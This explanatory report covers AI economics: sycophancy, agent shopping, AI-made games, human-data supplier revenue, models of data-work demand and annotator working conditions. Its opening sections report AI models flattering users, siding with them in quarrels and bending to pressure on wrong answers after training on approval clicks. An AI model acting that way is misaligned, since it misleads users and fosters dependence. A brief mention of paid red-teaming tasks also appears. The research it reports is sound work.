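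The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, the new model did well on the company's automatic tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the users' response.

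OpenAI changed its mind after two days of monitoring following the release. It altered the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

This is a company's explanation of its own mistake, and it doesn't establish how much of the change came from the clicks. But it shows that the company gave more weight to a measure of what users liked than to the judgment of people whose job was to assess the model. The quick reversal also shows that a company can have good reason to fix a problem once it becomes obvious. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a click, but it misses harm that users never notice or that they blame on something else.

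### What users reward

Later experiments with real people found the same tendency toward agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models descriptions of quarrels in which an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering AI or one that did not automatically take their side. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more, were more willing to use it again and rated its answers 9 percent higher, while the other people in these conflicts had no way to rate the answers.

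*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) compared four versions of one chatbot that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing the chatbot to accept a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82 percent of the time, the version with no special instructions 60 percent, and the most sycophantic version 9 percent. Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss political topics with one of the four versions, and another 198 use one to improve their emails. Participants rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

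However, the sycophantic versions scored no higher with users than the ordinary one, and the emails were equally good in every group. People may punish disagreement more than they reward praise. If so, ordinary chatbots may already flatter about as much as users' approval alone would encourage. But each version had only about 50 users per study, so the studies could easily have missed small differences.

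AI that flatters its users may also make other people less appealing to them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an AI that affirmed its users' views with a neutral one and found that, over time, the flattery made dealing with people feel like harder work. This harm to users benefits a company that depends on their attention, because a user who finds friends tiring has more time for the chatbot.

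### When software does the browsing

Advertisers pay for human attention because people make the purchases. The link between human attention and purchases weakens when a software agent, an AI system that acts for a person, browses and buys with that person's money. On his blog Noahpinion, Smith repeats an estimate that AI already accounts for over half of internet traffic. That traffic includes programs that only copy pages, so the estimate is weak evidence of how much shopping agents do.

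Human attention will stay scarce in the sense that nobody gets more than 24 hours a day, while AI can add almost any amount of material competing for those hours. But its price could still fall if AI agents do people's shopping. If an agent reorders detergent by comparing prices and reviews, a commercial aimed at the agent's owner is wasted. The manufacturer would do better to influence the agent, by writing product pages that models rate highly or by paying the company that runs it. Some of the money it now spends on reaching people would then go toward placement in the agent's search.

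People will still have to give their attention to things they enjoy firsthand, such as a film, a game or a meal with friends. They will also have to tell their agents what to look for, and a seller who can influence those instructions hardly needs to advertise afterward. Attention should therefore lose value fastest for routine purchases and keep it longest for entertainment and choices people want to make themselves.

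In every case, advertisers want people's attention because those people have money to spend. If AI took away most people's wages and no other income replaced them, their attention would be worth little to advertisers, even if they had all day to look at ads.

### Games made by people and by AI

People might also keep jobs making entertainment, either because they have better taste than machines or because buyers prefer things made by people. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested both ideas in a market for small computer games with 1,025 participants.

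Each designer started with a plain game, such as falling blocks or a bouncing ball, improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, and could play the game between rounds. For the games with no human designer, a language model wrote one paragraph of instructions for the same coding agent and could not test the result. Buyers then stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play the new game for at least a minute instead of the plain one. The computer drew a random price, and a buyer whose limit was above it paid that price and played, so buyers had no reason to misstate what the game was worth to them.

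Buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those designed by people. The designers and buyers were the same participants, so the designers knew their customers about as well as anyone could. Conlon and Schwardmann also recruited 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers. Their games did better than the amateurs' but worse than the AI's, and there was no group of exceptional human designers at the top of the market.

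Buyers rated the AI's games as more creative, though people might have hoped to have the advantage there. One likely reason is that the AI can produce ideas with almost no effort. The AI's single instruction for each game averaged 235 words, compared with 89 for all of a professional's messages about a game and 60 for an amateur's. Before they saw the AI's idea, amateurs expected its game to sell for 9 cents less than their own, and professionals expected 17 cents less.

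Knowing whether a person or an AI had designed a game made no detectable difference to buyers' offers. They offered 6.8 cents more for AI games when they didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. Without labels, they couldn't tell AI games from human ones. Telling them that a human designer would receive their money did not raise what they would pay either.

An AI had written the code for every game, though, so the label meant that a person had directed the work, not that it was handmade. Earlier studies have found that people value handmade goods more when they can see the effort behind them. The games were also cheap and anonymous, and lasted about a minute. Conlon and Schwardmann think their result applies to the creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about music or books, where buyers often follow a particular artist. They also leave open whether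 buyers would pay more for a game by someone they had come to know.

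## What AI companies pay for human work, and whether demand will last

Buyers in the games experiment paid nothing extra for a human designer, but AI companies still pay billions of dollars a year for human work. They buy most of it through suppliers that recruit people, give them tasks and sell the results. The suppliers expect demand to keep growing.

### A few suppliers and fewer customers

Mercor, a three-year-old company in San Francisco, hires doctors, lawyers, programmers and other professionals as contractors to write tasks and grade AI answers. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 percent came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Mercor has told investors that its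 top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

By the end of October, Mercor's revenue was running at $3 billion a year, up from $760 million at the end of 2025, according to an analyst's estimate in Sacra's *Mercor*. This rate scales recent revenue up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is far higher than the past year's revenue. In November, Mercor announced a $750 million funding round that valued it at $20 billion. Riley (2026) notes in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* that part of the money went to employees who sold shares, and that the company has not said how much.

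Surge AI had revenue of $1.4 billion in 2025, according to *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026). Sacra's *Surge AI* attributes the company's growth mainly to about 12 AI laboratories. Scale AI told Forbes that it took in just under $1 billion. Latka's figures for smaller suppliers are only a rough guide because its database mixes full-year revenue with annual rates.

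| Supplier | Revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | 2025 |
| Scale AI | Just under $1 billion | 2025 |
| micro1 | $1 billion | Unclear |
| Invisible | $410 million | Unclear |
| Turing | $300 million | Unclear |

The market has grown more slowly than Mercor. Together, Mercor, Surge and Scale took in roughly $2.1 billion in 2024 and $2.8 billion in 2025, an increase of about 30 percent, while Mercor's revenue grew at least tenfold. Mercor probably took some of its new business from Scale. In 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale and hired its chief executive. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* reports that Google then planned to stop using Scale, because rival laboratories feared that their plans would leak to Meta. A month after the investment, Scale cut 200 employees and stopped working with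 500 contractors, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment*.

Mercor also lost a large customer, Meta, which stopped working with it after a security breach in March 2026, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Mercor kept growing, but a supplier with so few customers can suddenly lose a large part of its work, and its contractors lose that work too.

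### What contractors receive

Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose from about 27 percent in 2025 to 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecasts 46 percent for 2027 and 56 percent for 2030. Contractors' pay is a direct cost, so under this forecast they would receive at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2030, down from about 67 cents now.

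Hourly rates depend heavily on how scarce the knowledge is. *Scale AI Slashed Contractors as Surge AI Quietly Hit $1.4B Run Rate* (Pietro R., 2026), an article on a job-listing site, reports that Surge AI pays $18 to $24 an hour. Sacra puts average pay at Mercor, which supplies specialists, above $85. ForkLog reports that at Labelbox, another supplier of specialists, about 20 percent of contractors earn more than $90 an hour and nearly 10 percent more than $120. ForkLog also repeats a prediction that top experts will soon earn $150 to $250 an hour.

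A high hourly rate doesn't mean a high income. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* of more than five million experts "in our network getting paid" to train AI. Two-thirds of $614 million divided among five million people is about $82 each for half a year, or roughly one hour's work at the average rate, so most of the network must earn little or nothing. Sacra counts over 30,000 contractors active in a given week, though this figure may predate much of this year's growth. If 30,000 people had shared the money, each would have earned about $525 a week for six hours' work.

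### Does human data cost more than computing?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that human data cost 3.1 times as much as training compute in 2024. They divided the total revenue of major data suppliers, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, by the computing cost of training six leading models released that year, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1-405B.

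The suppliers' revenue includes sales to every customer for every purpose, but the computing cost includes only the final training run of each model, not earlier experiments or work on other models. Zhu and Kang state this exclusion, but their result depends on it. OpenAI alone spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is more than the combined revenue of Scale, Surge and Mercor that year.

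Zhu and Kang also report that labeling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, which they say is largely due to Mercor, a company that started from almost nothing. The whole market is unlikely to have grown that fast, because the industry would then have taken in only about $24 million in 2023, when Scale was already seven years old.

Their two examples of single models depend on an assumed price of $100 a sample. Training MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 samples, which would have cost $14 million at that price, or 28 times as much as the computing. Training SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, took $360 of computing and 600 annotations, which would have cost $60,000. In both cases, the data would still have cost more than the computing at $10 a sample. But MiniMax did not disclose what it paid, and below about $3.60 a sample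 its data would have cost less than the computing. A sample that another model generates, or that someone copies from an existing test, can easily cost less than that.

Company accounts give a better comparison. Epoch AI divided the spending of three AI companies into categories, none of which is human data. If purchased data falls under staff or other costs, those categories set an upper limit on it:

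| Company and period | Computing for research and training | Staff | Other costs, excluding computing to run products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion, including other costs | Included under staff |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | $86 million |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | $48 million |

In all three cases, computing cost more than all the spending that could have included human data. The Anthropic figures are the least certain, because they come from press reports of near-final projections and the $4.1 billion for training may include some spending on data.

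OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on experts and training environments, according to ForkLog, while its research and development cost $19.2 billion, according to TechSpot. Human data was therefore about 5 percent of research and development spending, or less if much of the money for environments went on software.

Zhu and Kang's claim can still hold for a developer who has a good base model and wants to improve it at one task. The chips for a short training run may cost less than the experts who write the problems. But the companies that buy most of the human data spend far more on computing than on that data. This gives contractors some short-term security, because a company that replaced all of them would save only a few percent of its research budget. It would have a stronger reason to replace them if waiting for their grades left expensive chips idle.

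### Forecasts from sellers and buyers

Foody writes that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models improve. Mercor's growth is consistent with this, but Foody was announcing a funding round, and investors pay more for a company if they expect its market to last. Adarsh Hiremath, Mercor's other chief executive, argues that a model can do well on public tests and still fail when it has to work with a particular company's systems and policies. Mercor therefore expects to sell tests and training to ordinary businesses.

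The company forecasts that AI startups and large businesses will account for more of its revenue than foundation-model makers by 2028, and that the model makers' share will fall below a third by 2030. One of its investors, Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, also expects businesses to become major buyers as open models improve. Model makers still provided 91 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, so there is little evidence for these forecasts yet. Mercor is also still seeking more model makers as customers. It plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and sell to Chinese model developers, according to Osawa in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

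Mercor's spending suggests that it is preparing for less human grading. In July it bought Deeptune, which builds copies of business software where AI agents can practice. It also spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries, according to Foody, who says this makes its staff better at their jobs. If practice environments replace some human feedback, Mercor can sell the environments, but its contractors will lose that work.

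Some of these products are also one-time purchases. Copies of websites for training agents often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, according to SemiAnalysis. At that price, 500 copies would cost $10 million, and OpenAI wouldn't have to replace them until the real sites changed enough to make the copies useless. Total spending on environments is much larger. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them within a year.

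AI companies' forecasts of their own data spending differ even more. OpenAI once expected its yearly data costs to fall from $500 million to $200 million toward the end of the decade, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. That forecast is probably out of date, because it put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $4 billion and the company made about $13 billion. ForkLog reports a plan to spend $8 billion on experts and environments by 2030, which is 40 times the $200 million in the earlier forecast.

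Even $8 billion would be a small part of OpenAI's budget. The company plans to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030, according to The Decoder. That leaves roughly $110 billion a year for 2028 to 2030, so human data and environments would be about 7 percent of training costs. If this plan is right, OpenAI expects to need much more human data, but not to spend a much larger share of its budget on it.

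### The "No Last Mile" model

*No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) argues that data work is permanent, because AI systems keep going out of date. A new model release can break an old test, customers can start asking about new products, and a company or regulator can change what counts as a good answer. Someone then has to find and correct the resulting errors. This contradicts the common view that data work is temporary because people are needed only until models are good enough.

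The paper lists no affiliations for its four authors, but it refers to "our platform data" on contracts and hourly rates, so at least some of them appear to have ties to a company that matches workers with such jobs. That company would benefit if policymakers accepted the paper's argument. Readers can still check the mathematics themselves.

In the model, some workers (L_U) produce ordinary goods and services, while others (L_S) do data work. Output is

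Y = Ā × k^γ × K^α × L_U^(1−α).

K is capital, which stays fixed, and α is the weight on capital. Ā is a constant. The stock of AI capability is k, and γ is the percentage by which output rises when k rises by 1 percent. Capability changes from year to year according to

next year's k = (1 − δ) × k + η × L_S,

where δ is the fraction that goes out of date each year and η is the capability that one data worker adds in a year. In a steady state, the workers replace exactly what is lost, so k = η × L_S / δ.

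Workers move to whichever job pays more until both pay the same. One more worker in ordinary production adds (1 − α) × Y / L_U to output. One more data worker adds η units of capability, and each unit raises yearly output by γ × Y / k. That gain shrinks by δ each year as the capability ages, and future output counts for less at the discount rate r, so the unit is worth γ × Y / (k × (r + δ)) in total. Equal pay therefore means

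η × γ × Y / (k × (r + δ)) = (1 − α) × Y / L_U.

Replacing k with η × L_S / δ cancels both η and Y, which leaves

L_S / L_U = γδ / ((1 − α)(r + δ)).

The share of all workers who do data work is then

s* = γδ / (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ)).

This share is above zero whenever γ and δ are. At the midpoints of the ranges Ansari and colleagues use (γ = 0.05, δ = 0.165, α = 0.365 and r = 0.04), the share is 0.00825 / 0.1384, or about 6 percent. In a country with 100 million workers, that would be about six million people. But the paper defines data work much more broadly than annotation. Its definition would include an insurance clerk who handles the claims an AI system can't process.

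The result depends mostly on γ. The share is 2.5 percent if γ is 0.02 and 9.2 percent if γ is 0.08. Changing δ from 0.08 to 0.25 raises the share only from 5 to 6.4 percent. Ansari and colleagues drew 200,000 random combinations from their ranges, and 95 percent of the results fell between 2.6 and 9.3 percent. But this spread reflects only the ranges they chose, and they did not estimate γ from data on human-data work.

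They call their figure a conservative lower bound, partly because many firms can reuse the same improvement. This reasoning is doubtful because the formula already bases data workers' pay on the full benefit of their work to the economy, whereas the company that hires them captures only part of that benefit. If it captured a quarter, the share would fall to about 1.6 percent.

An extended version of the model divides work into families of similar tasks. As a family matures, each improvement takes less labor, so workers move to newer families, and pay is highest where the work is valuable and few people can do it. The model's pay prediction is consistent with the gap between $20 and $120 an hour, but so is almost any model in which scarce skills pay more.

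### Who keeps AI up to date

The model's result that people are always needed follows only from an assumption in its equation for next year's k, that nothing except human labor, L_S, adds to AI capability. With δ at 0.165, an economy that stopped all data work would lose about five-sixths of its AI capability in ten years, no matter how good its AI models were at writing tests or correcting errors.

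Machines can be added with one more term:

next year's k = (1 − δ) × k + η × L_S + μ × M,

where M is the amount of machine work and μ is the capability each unit adds. If a worker costs w and a unit of machine work costs p, then a unit of capability costs w/η from a person and p/μ from a machine. Companies buy from whichever is cheaper, so human work survives only where w/η is no higher than p/μ.

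Suppose a change in tax law makes hundreds of rubrics out of date. An accountant who earns $90 an hour can fix three an hour, at $30 each. A model's attempt costs $4, including an automatic check, and one attempt in five succeeds, so each fixed rubric costs $20. To match that price, the accountant would have to accept $60 an hour. If the cost of an attempt fell to $1, the accountant would have to accept $15. Rubrics would still need repairs as the law kept changing, as Ansari and colleagues say, but no accountant would need to make them.

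In practice, machines may replace people less completely. If each repair needed both a machine and a person, cheaper machines could raise demand for people, as in the grading example with a low elasticity of substitution. But machines are already far cheaper for some work. In OpenAI's test on reproducing machine learning papers, a model's grading cost $66. An expert who took 20 hours would have to work for $3.30 an hour to match that. The expert's grades were more reliable, so a company that needed the extra accuracy might still pay for them.

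People may keep the authority to decide what counts as a good answer, but using that authority takes little labor. A hospital board may need only one meeting to change its policy on painkillers, but rewriting every rubric that mentions painkillers takes far more work.

### Wages when computing can do any job

Restrepo starts from the opposite assumption, that computing can eventually do every kind of economically valuable work. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

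X = L + Q / a,

where L is human labor, Q is the computing power assigned to that work, and a is the computing needed to replace one unit of human labor. For some jobs a may be enormous, but it is always finite. The total supply of computing grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and accessory work. Bottleneck work must grow or become ever more valuable for the economy to keep growing. Likely examples are energy, logistics and science. The economy can keep growing even if the amount of accessory work stays fixed and its price stays limited. Restrepo suggests that accessory work may include the arts, fine dining and academic economics.

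All bottleneck work is eventually automated. If only people did it, the amount done would stay fixed while computing expanded everything else, and the work would become so valuable that using some computing for it would raise output. Some accessory work may stay entirely human, because there are already enough people to do it and the computing is more valuable elsewhere.

Computing and labor then simply add together. In the case where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

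Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is now all the computing in the economy, H is the computing it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of computing. A worker earns A times the computing that would replace them. Labor's share of income is H / (Q + H). If H is 100 and Q is also 100, workers receive half of all income. When Q reaches 900 they receive 10 percent, and at 9,900 they receive 1 percent. Their wages are the same in all three cases. People who do accessory work that machines leave alone earn less than the cost of replacing them.

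Restrepo argues that workers as a group end up with higher total wages than before AI could do their jobs, because they could otherwise set up a zone without AI and earn what they used to. Restrepo notes that the argument fails if AI uses up a finite resource that human workers also need, such as land. The argument also doesn't cover how the total is divided, so many individuals could lose.

The timing is very uncertain. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers, which made those computers equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Even at the lower estimate per brain, computing would have to grow about 80,000-fold to match eight billion people, which would take about 16 years if it doubled every year. But a model may need much less computing than a brain to do a particular job, so wages for grading could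 reach the cost of using a machine instead long before wages in general do.

In Restrepo's model, the premise of the "No Last Mile" argument also leads to the opposite conclusion. If keeping AI up to date is essential to growth, it is a bottleneck, and computing takes over bottleneck work. The exception would be work that no amount of computing can replace. Restrepo argues that therapy would not qualify, because people would give up a human therapist for a sufficiently good artificial one. A patient's own report of pain might qualify, though patients usually give it for free.

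Both results could be true, because Ansari and colleagues calculate a share of workers, while Restrepo calculates labor's share of income. Six percent of workers could do data work in an economy where all workers together received 1 percent of income. The two papers disagree about whether machines can take over the renewal of AI, and what happens to pay when they can.

### Telling the two views apart

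Rising revenue at Mercor and rising pay for experts don't show whether demand will last. In Restrepo's model, if AI learns different jobs at different times, people in the last jobs to be automated can temporarily earn far more than they will later. A radiologist who earns $200 an hour grading scans might have a permanent career or only a few more years of work.

A better test would follow the same task through several generations of models. For example, each time new regulations force an insurer to update its claims system, a researcher could record the human hours, the hourly pay and the cost of having a machine make the same update to the same standard. If Ansari and colleagues are right, each new regulation should still create substantial human work, even as machines get cheaper. If Restrepo is right, human hours or pay should fall along with the machine's cost. Ansari and colleagues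 already propose studying how labor and pay respond to model releases and policy changes, but they would also have to measure the share of updating done by machines.

New kinds of work could keep people employed after machines take over the old ones, so the test also needs to measure how long each new kind depends on people. If 100 new kinds appear every year and each needs people for three years, people are working on 300 kinds at any time. If machines learn each one in three months, that number falls to 25, and 1,200 new kinds would have to appear every year to bring it back to 300.

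## Working conditions in annotation

AI companies may not need annotators in ten years, but they need them now and spend billions of dollars a year on their work. Doing valuable work has not been enough to secure good treatment for many annotators. Some earn professional fees, but many others wait for tasks without pay, work against timers and can lose their accounts without learning why.

### From laboratory to worker

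Vendors that sell annotation work to AI companies either run an online platform that hands out tasks or pass the work to staffing firms. Google, for example, buys ratings of its AI products from GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. GlobalLogic employs some raters directly and gets others through at least seven subcontractors, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, published the report with the advocacy group TechEquity in September 2025. It draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them.

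Under this arrangement, Google decides how many ratings it wants and how fast, but another company answers for the working conditions. After GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 contractors in 2025, Google told Wired that it audits its suppliers against a code of conduct, but that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions. A worker at Digitive, one of the subcontractors, described a meeting where the manager of the Google rating projects told raters to work faster or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet won the next project.

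The demand for annotation is also irregular. A laboratory may want a thousand raters for two weeks and then none until its next model is ready. A vendor that guarantees its raters fixed hours bears the cost of the idle weeks and has to charge more, while one that pays only for finished tasks leaves that cost with the workers and can charge less. AWU-CWA and TechEquity suspect that GlobalLogic uses its subcontractors in this way, by making them bid against one another.

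### Who bears the risk

The survey shows how many of the ordinary risks of running a business end up with the workers:

| Risk | What happens to the worker | Survey result |
|---|---|---|
| No tasks are available | Waits at the computer | 66% wait at least three hours a week; only 30% receive pay for such time |
| The vendor needs to check skills | Takes a qualification test | 53% receive no pay for tests |
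| A project needs new skills | Goes through training | 26% receive no pay for training; 56% among independent contractors |
| A task takes longer than planned | Rushes, skips it or works past the paid time | More than half of those with time estimates find them often too short |
| Software or a manager flags the account | Loses access to work | 31% have had a suspension, and 88% of those went unpaid during it |

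The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435. Eight more hours of unpaid waiting would lower the real wage to $11.76 an hour. Only 22 respondents had done this calculation, and 73 percent of them believed they had earned less than the minimum wage some of the time. A quarter of all respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes.

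Timers can cut pay further. A rater at Telus, another vendor, described having five paid minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours. A rater paid $14 an hour who spends ten minutes on that video effectively earns $7 an hour. On Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, one worker had two-hour tasks that paid nothing, even for competent work, unless the worker got a model to misbehave before time ran out.

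Suspensions are harder to plan for. A former Outlier worker lost access for three months after a notice about community guidelines, and the only reply to the worker's email looked like an automatic template. A manager the worker liked eventually got the account restored, and the worker concluded that automatic flagging alone had caused the suspension. Another worker described someone whose account disappeared with nearly $1,000 in it and was restored two years later. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, said that platforms explain their silence as a way to keep out scammers. Fraud is a real problem for platforms, but it doesn't explain why an honest worker can't get a person to review a suspension.

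Many workers sign nondisclosure agreements that prevent them from describing their work on a résumé, which makes it harder to leave for another job. Some don't know what their work is for. One worker who had labeled satellite images wondered how the buyer used them.

These percentages describe the respondents, not American data workers in general. The union tested the questions on its own members, then spread the survey through social media and worker networks, where unhappy workers are probably more likely to answer. Both sponsors campaign for better conditions. A grievance is more likely to affect a worker's answer about how good the training was than an answer about whether a test was paid.

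Workers have also studied their own jobs. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, people who label data or review content in 13 countries choose the questions, gather testimony from colleagues and decide how to publish it. Tech Policy Press' *Data Workers in Their Own Voices* traces the method to a list of 100 questions that Karl Marx drew up for workers in 1880. *Reclaiming Scientific Inquiry as a Tool for Workers' Struggle*, by Sachenbacher, a member of the core research team, describes unpaid wages, strict performance targets, secrecy agreements, isolation, sexual violence that workplaces treat as normal, and lasting trauma. It reports that all these problems appeared to some degree in every inquiry and that neither employers nor established unions gave workers much help.

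The project is openly Marxist and aims to help workers organize, which makes it unsuitable for estimating how common each abuse is. It is better evidence of how the abuses happen, since the researchers know the work and their colleagues will tell them things they wouldn't tell an outsider. Its findings on secrecy, wages and pressure also match those of the American survey, although the two projects reached very different workers.

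Fairwork, a research project, scores online platforms against five principles of fair work to help buyers compare working conditions. Several other groups have published standards for contracting. A laboratory that wanted to treat annotators well could easily find out how, but AWU-CWA and TechEquity write that no major technology company has adopted the policies these groups recommend.

### Why the need for accuracy does not protect raters

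The survey suggests that companies' interest in accurate human judgments gives them only a weak incentive to allow annotators enough time and training. Only 13 percent of respondents said they had been trained for every task they received. In late 2024, Google stopped encouraging raters to skip answers outside their expertise and had them rate the parts they understood. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater, told the media outlet More Perfect Union that managers instructed raters to ask Gemini, Google's own model, when they didn't know something, which would mean Google was paying people for judgments that its model had partly supplied.

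One reason is that a buyer can improve accuracy by adding raters instead of giving each one more time. As with model judges, the majority verdict of three hurried raters is much more reliable than any one rater's verdict if their mistakes are independent. It may be as good as the judgment of one careful rater who takes three times as long.

Having many annotators doesn't help when they all make the same mistake, for example because the instructions are bad. A fact-checker in Florida described instructions that went through three or four revisions and wasted hundreds of hours, and guessed that the instructions caused 75 percent of all poor or unusable work. If that is right, clearer instructions would benefit the laboratory too. But some of the wasted hours were unpaid, and the vendor would have a stronger reason to get the instructions right the first time if it had to pay for every hour.

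### Disturbing material, and Kenya since 2023

Some annotators read or watch disturbing material from the internet so that a model can learn to recognize it or refuse to produce it. In the American survey, 70 percent had received a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11 percent said they would lose their job if they did not sign. A Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying and animals being tortured said that opting out might mean having no tasks.

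Employers did little to limit the harm. Sixty-two percent of respondents said their employer provided no mental health support, and 1 percent had a time limit on such work. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at the contractor Accenture, suggested that companies move people out of these roles after six months to a year and into other work at the same pay.

In the best-known case, TIME reported in January 2023 that Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, Kenya, had paid workers between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI, and that OpenAI had paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered other costs and the salaries of supervisors and quality checkers. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. Just Tech's *Data Work and Its Layers of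 Invisibility* also puts pay for such work in Asia, Latin America and Africa at under $2 an hour.

Workers there formed the African Content Moderators Union in 2023, after problems at Sama that Mathenge documents in *Data Workers Organizing*. Moderators who had reviewed Facebook posts for Sama sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, over their dismissal. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the case could go ahead. The ruling means that other foreign clients may also have to answer in Kenyan courts for what happens at their suppliers.

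In December 2024, the moderators' lawyers filed medical reports diagnosing more than 140 of their clients with post-traumatic stress disorder. Because these people were part of a lawsuit, the figure doesn't show how common the disorder is among moderators, but it is large for one workplace. Meta said that its contracts require suppliers to provide counseling and to pay above the local industry standard. Facebook had already agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle American moderators' claims of psychological harm.

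Complaints from Kenya have continued. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes underpaid Kenyans who train models, moderate content and power sex chatbots, and are organizing through the Data Labelers Association. More than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative, according to *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* (Nabiswa). In September 2026, the French union CGT and two Kenyan organizations served formal notice on Teleperformance, the French company that is the world's largest call center operator, accusing its Kenyan subsidiary of violating workers' fundamental rights (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026).

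### Professionals who teach models their jobs

Specialists in rich countries do a different kind of annotation for much better pay. The supplier Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each a day on average, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). It recently advertised for a physicist who specializes in general relativity and a physician with primary care experience in Rwanda, according to Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026). Rates for such work can exceed $150 an hour, but Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds that even the most highly qualified workers can easily be let go.

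Expert annotators' complaints resemble those of ordinary raters. Amanda Brown, a biology professor in Texas who worked through Mercor and its competitor Handshake, told The New York Times that the pay looked good at first, but then the hours grew, the deadlines tightened and the feedback became demoralizing. At GlobalLogic, one rater's time for checking about 500 words of AI text fell from 30 minutes to 15. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer who rates Google's AI products, had to flag violent and sexual material that the job description had not mentioned.

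These workers can also see their skills lose value. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist, trained models in Portuguese and creative writing for Mercor. Within about a week, the model no longer needed the corrections. Perez Sands has since taken a job in sales. In the American survey, 36 percent of respondents believed that they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52 percent believed that they were training it to replace other people's. One respondent had rated AI answers to tasks about rating AI.

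All these accounts come from people who agreed to talk to reporters, and someone happy with earning $10,000 on weekends makes a weaker story. Professionals also have more to fall back on. Brown had a university post, whereas the Telus rater in Virginia who earned $14 an hour had no other main income.

### Why pay differs so much

The gap between $2 and $150 an hour depends much more on how easily workers and laboratories can do without each other than on how much each kind of work adds to a model. A model that produces graphic abuse is hard to sell, so filtering out such text may be worth as much to a laboratory as the problems a physicist writes.

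A simple bargaining model makes this concrete. Let o be what a worker could earn elsewhere, r what the buyer would have to pay the next-best supplier for the same work, and b the share of the difference that the worker manages to win. The wage is then

w = o + b × (r − o).

Suppose a doctor can earn $90 an hour in a clinic, and the laboratory would have to pay $170 for a comparable specialist. If they split the difference equally, the doctor gets $130. With the same split, a labeler in Nairobi who could earn $1.50 an hour elsewhere, and whose replacement would cost $2.10, gets $1.80. Winning the whole difference would add only 30 cents to the labeler's hourly wage. An equal split would give the same wages even if either person's work added $500 an hour to the laboratory's revenue, because the added revenue only sets an upper limit on what the laboratory will pay.

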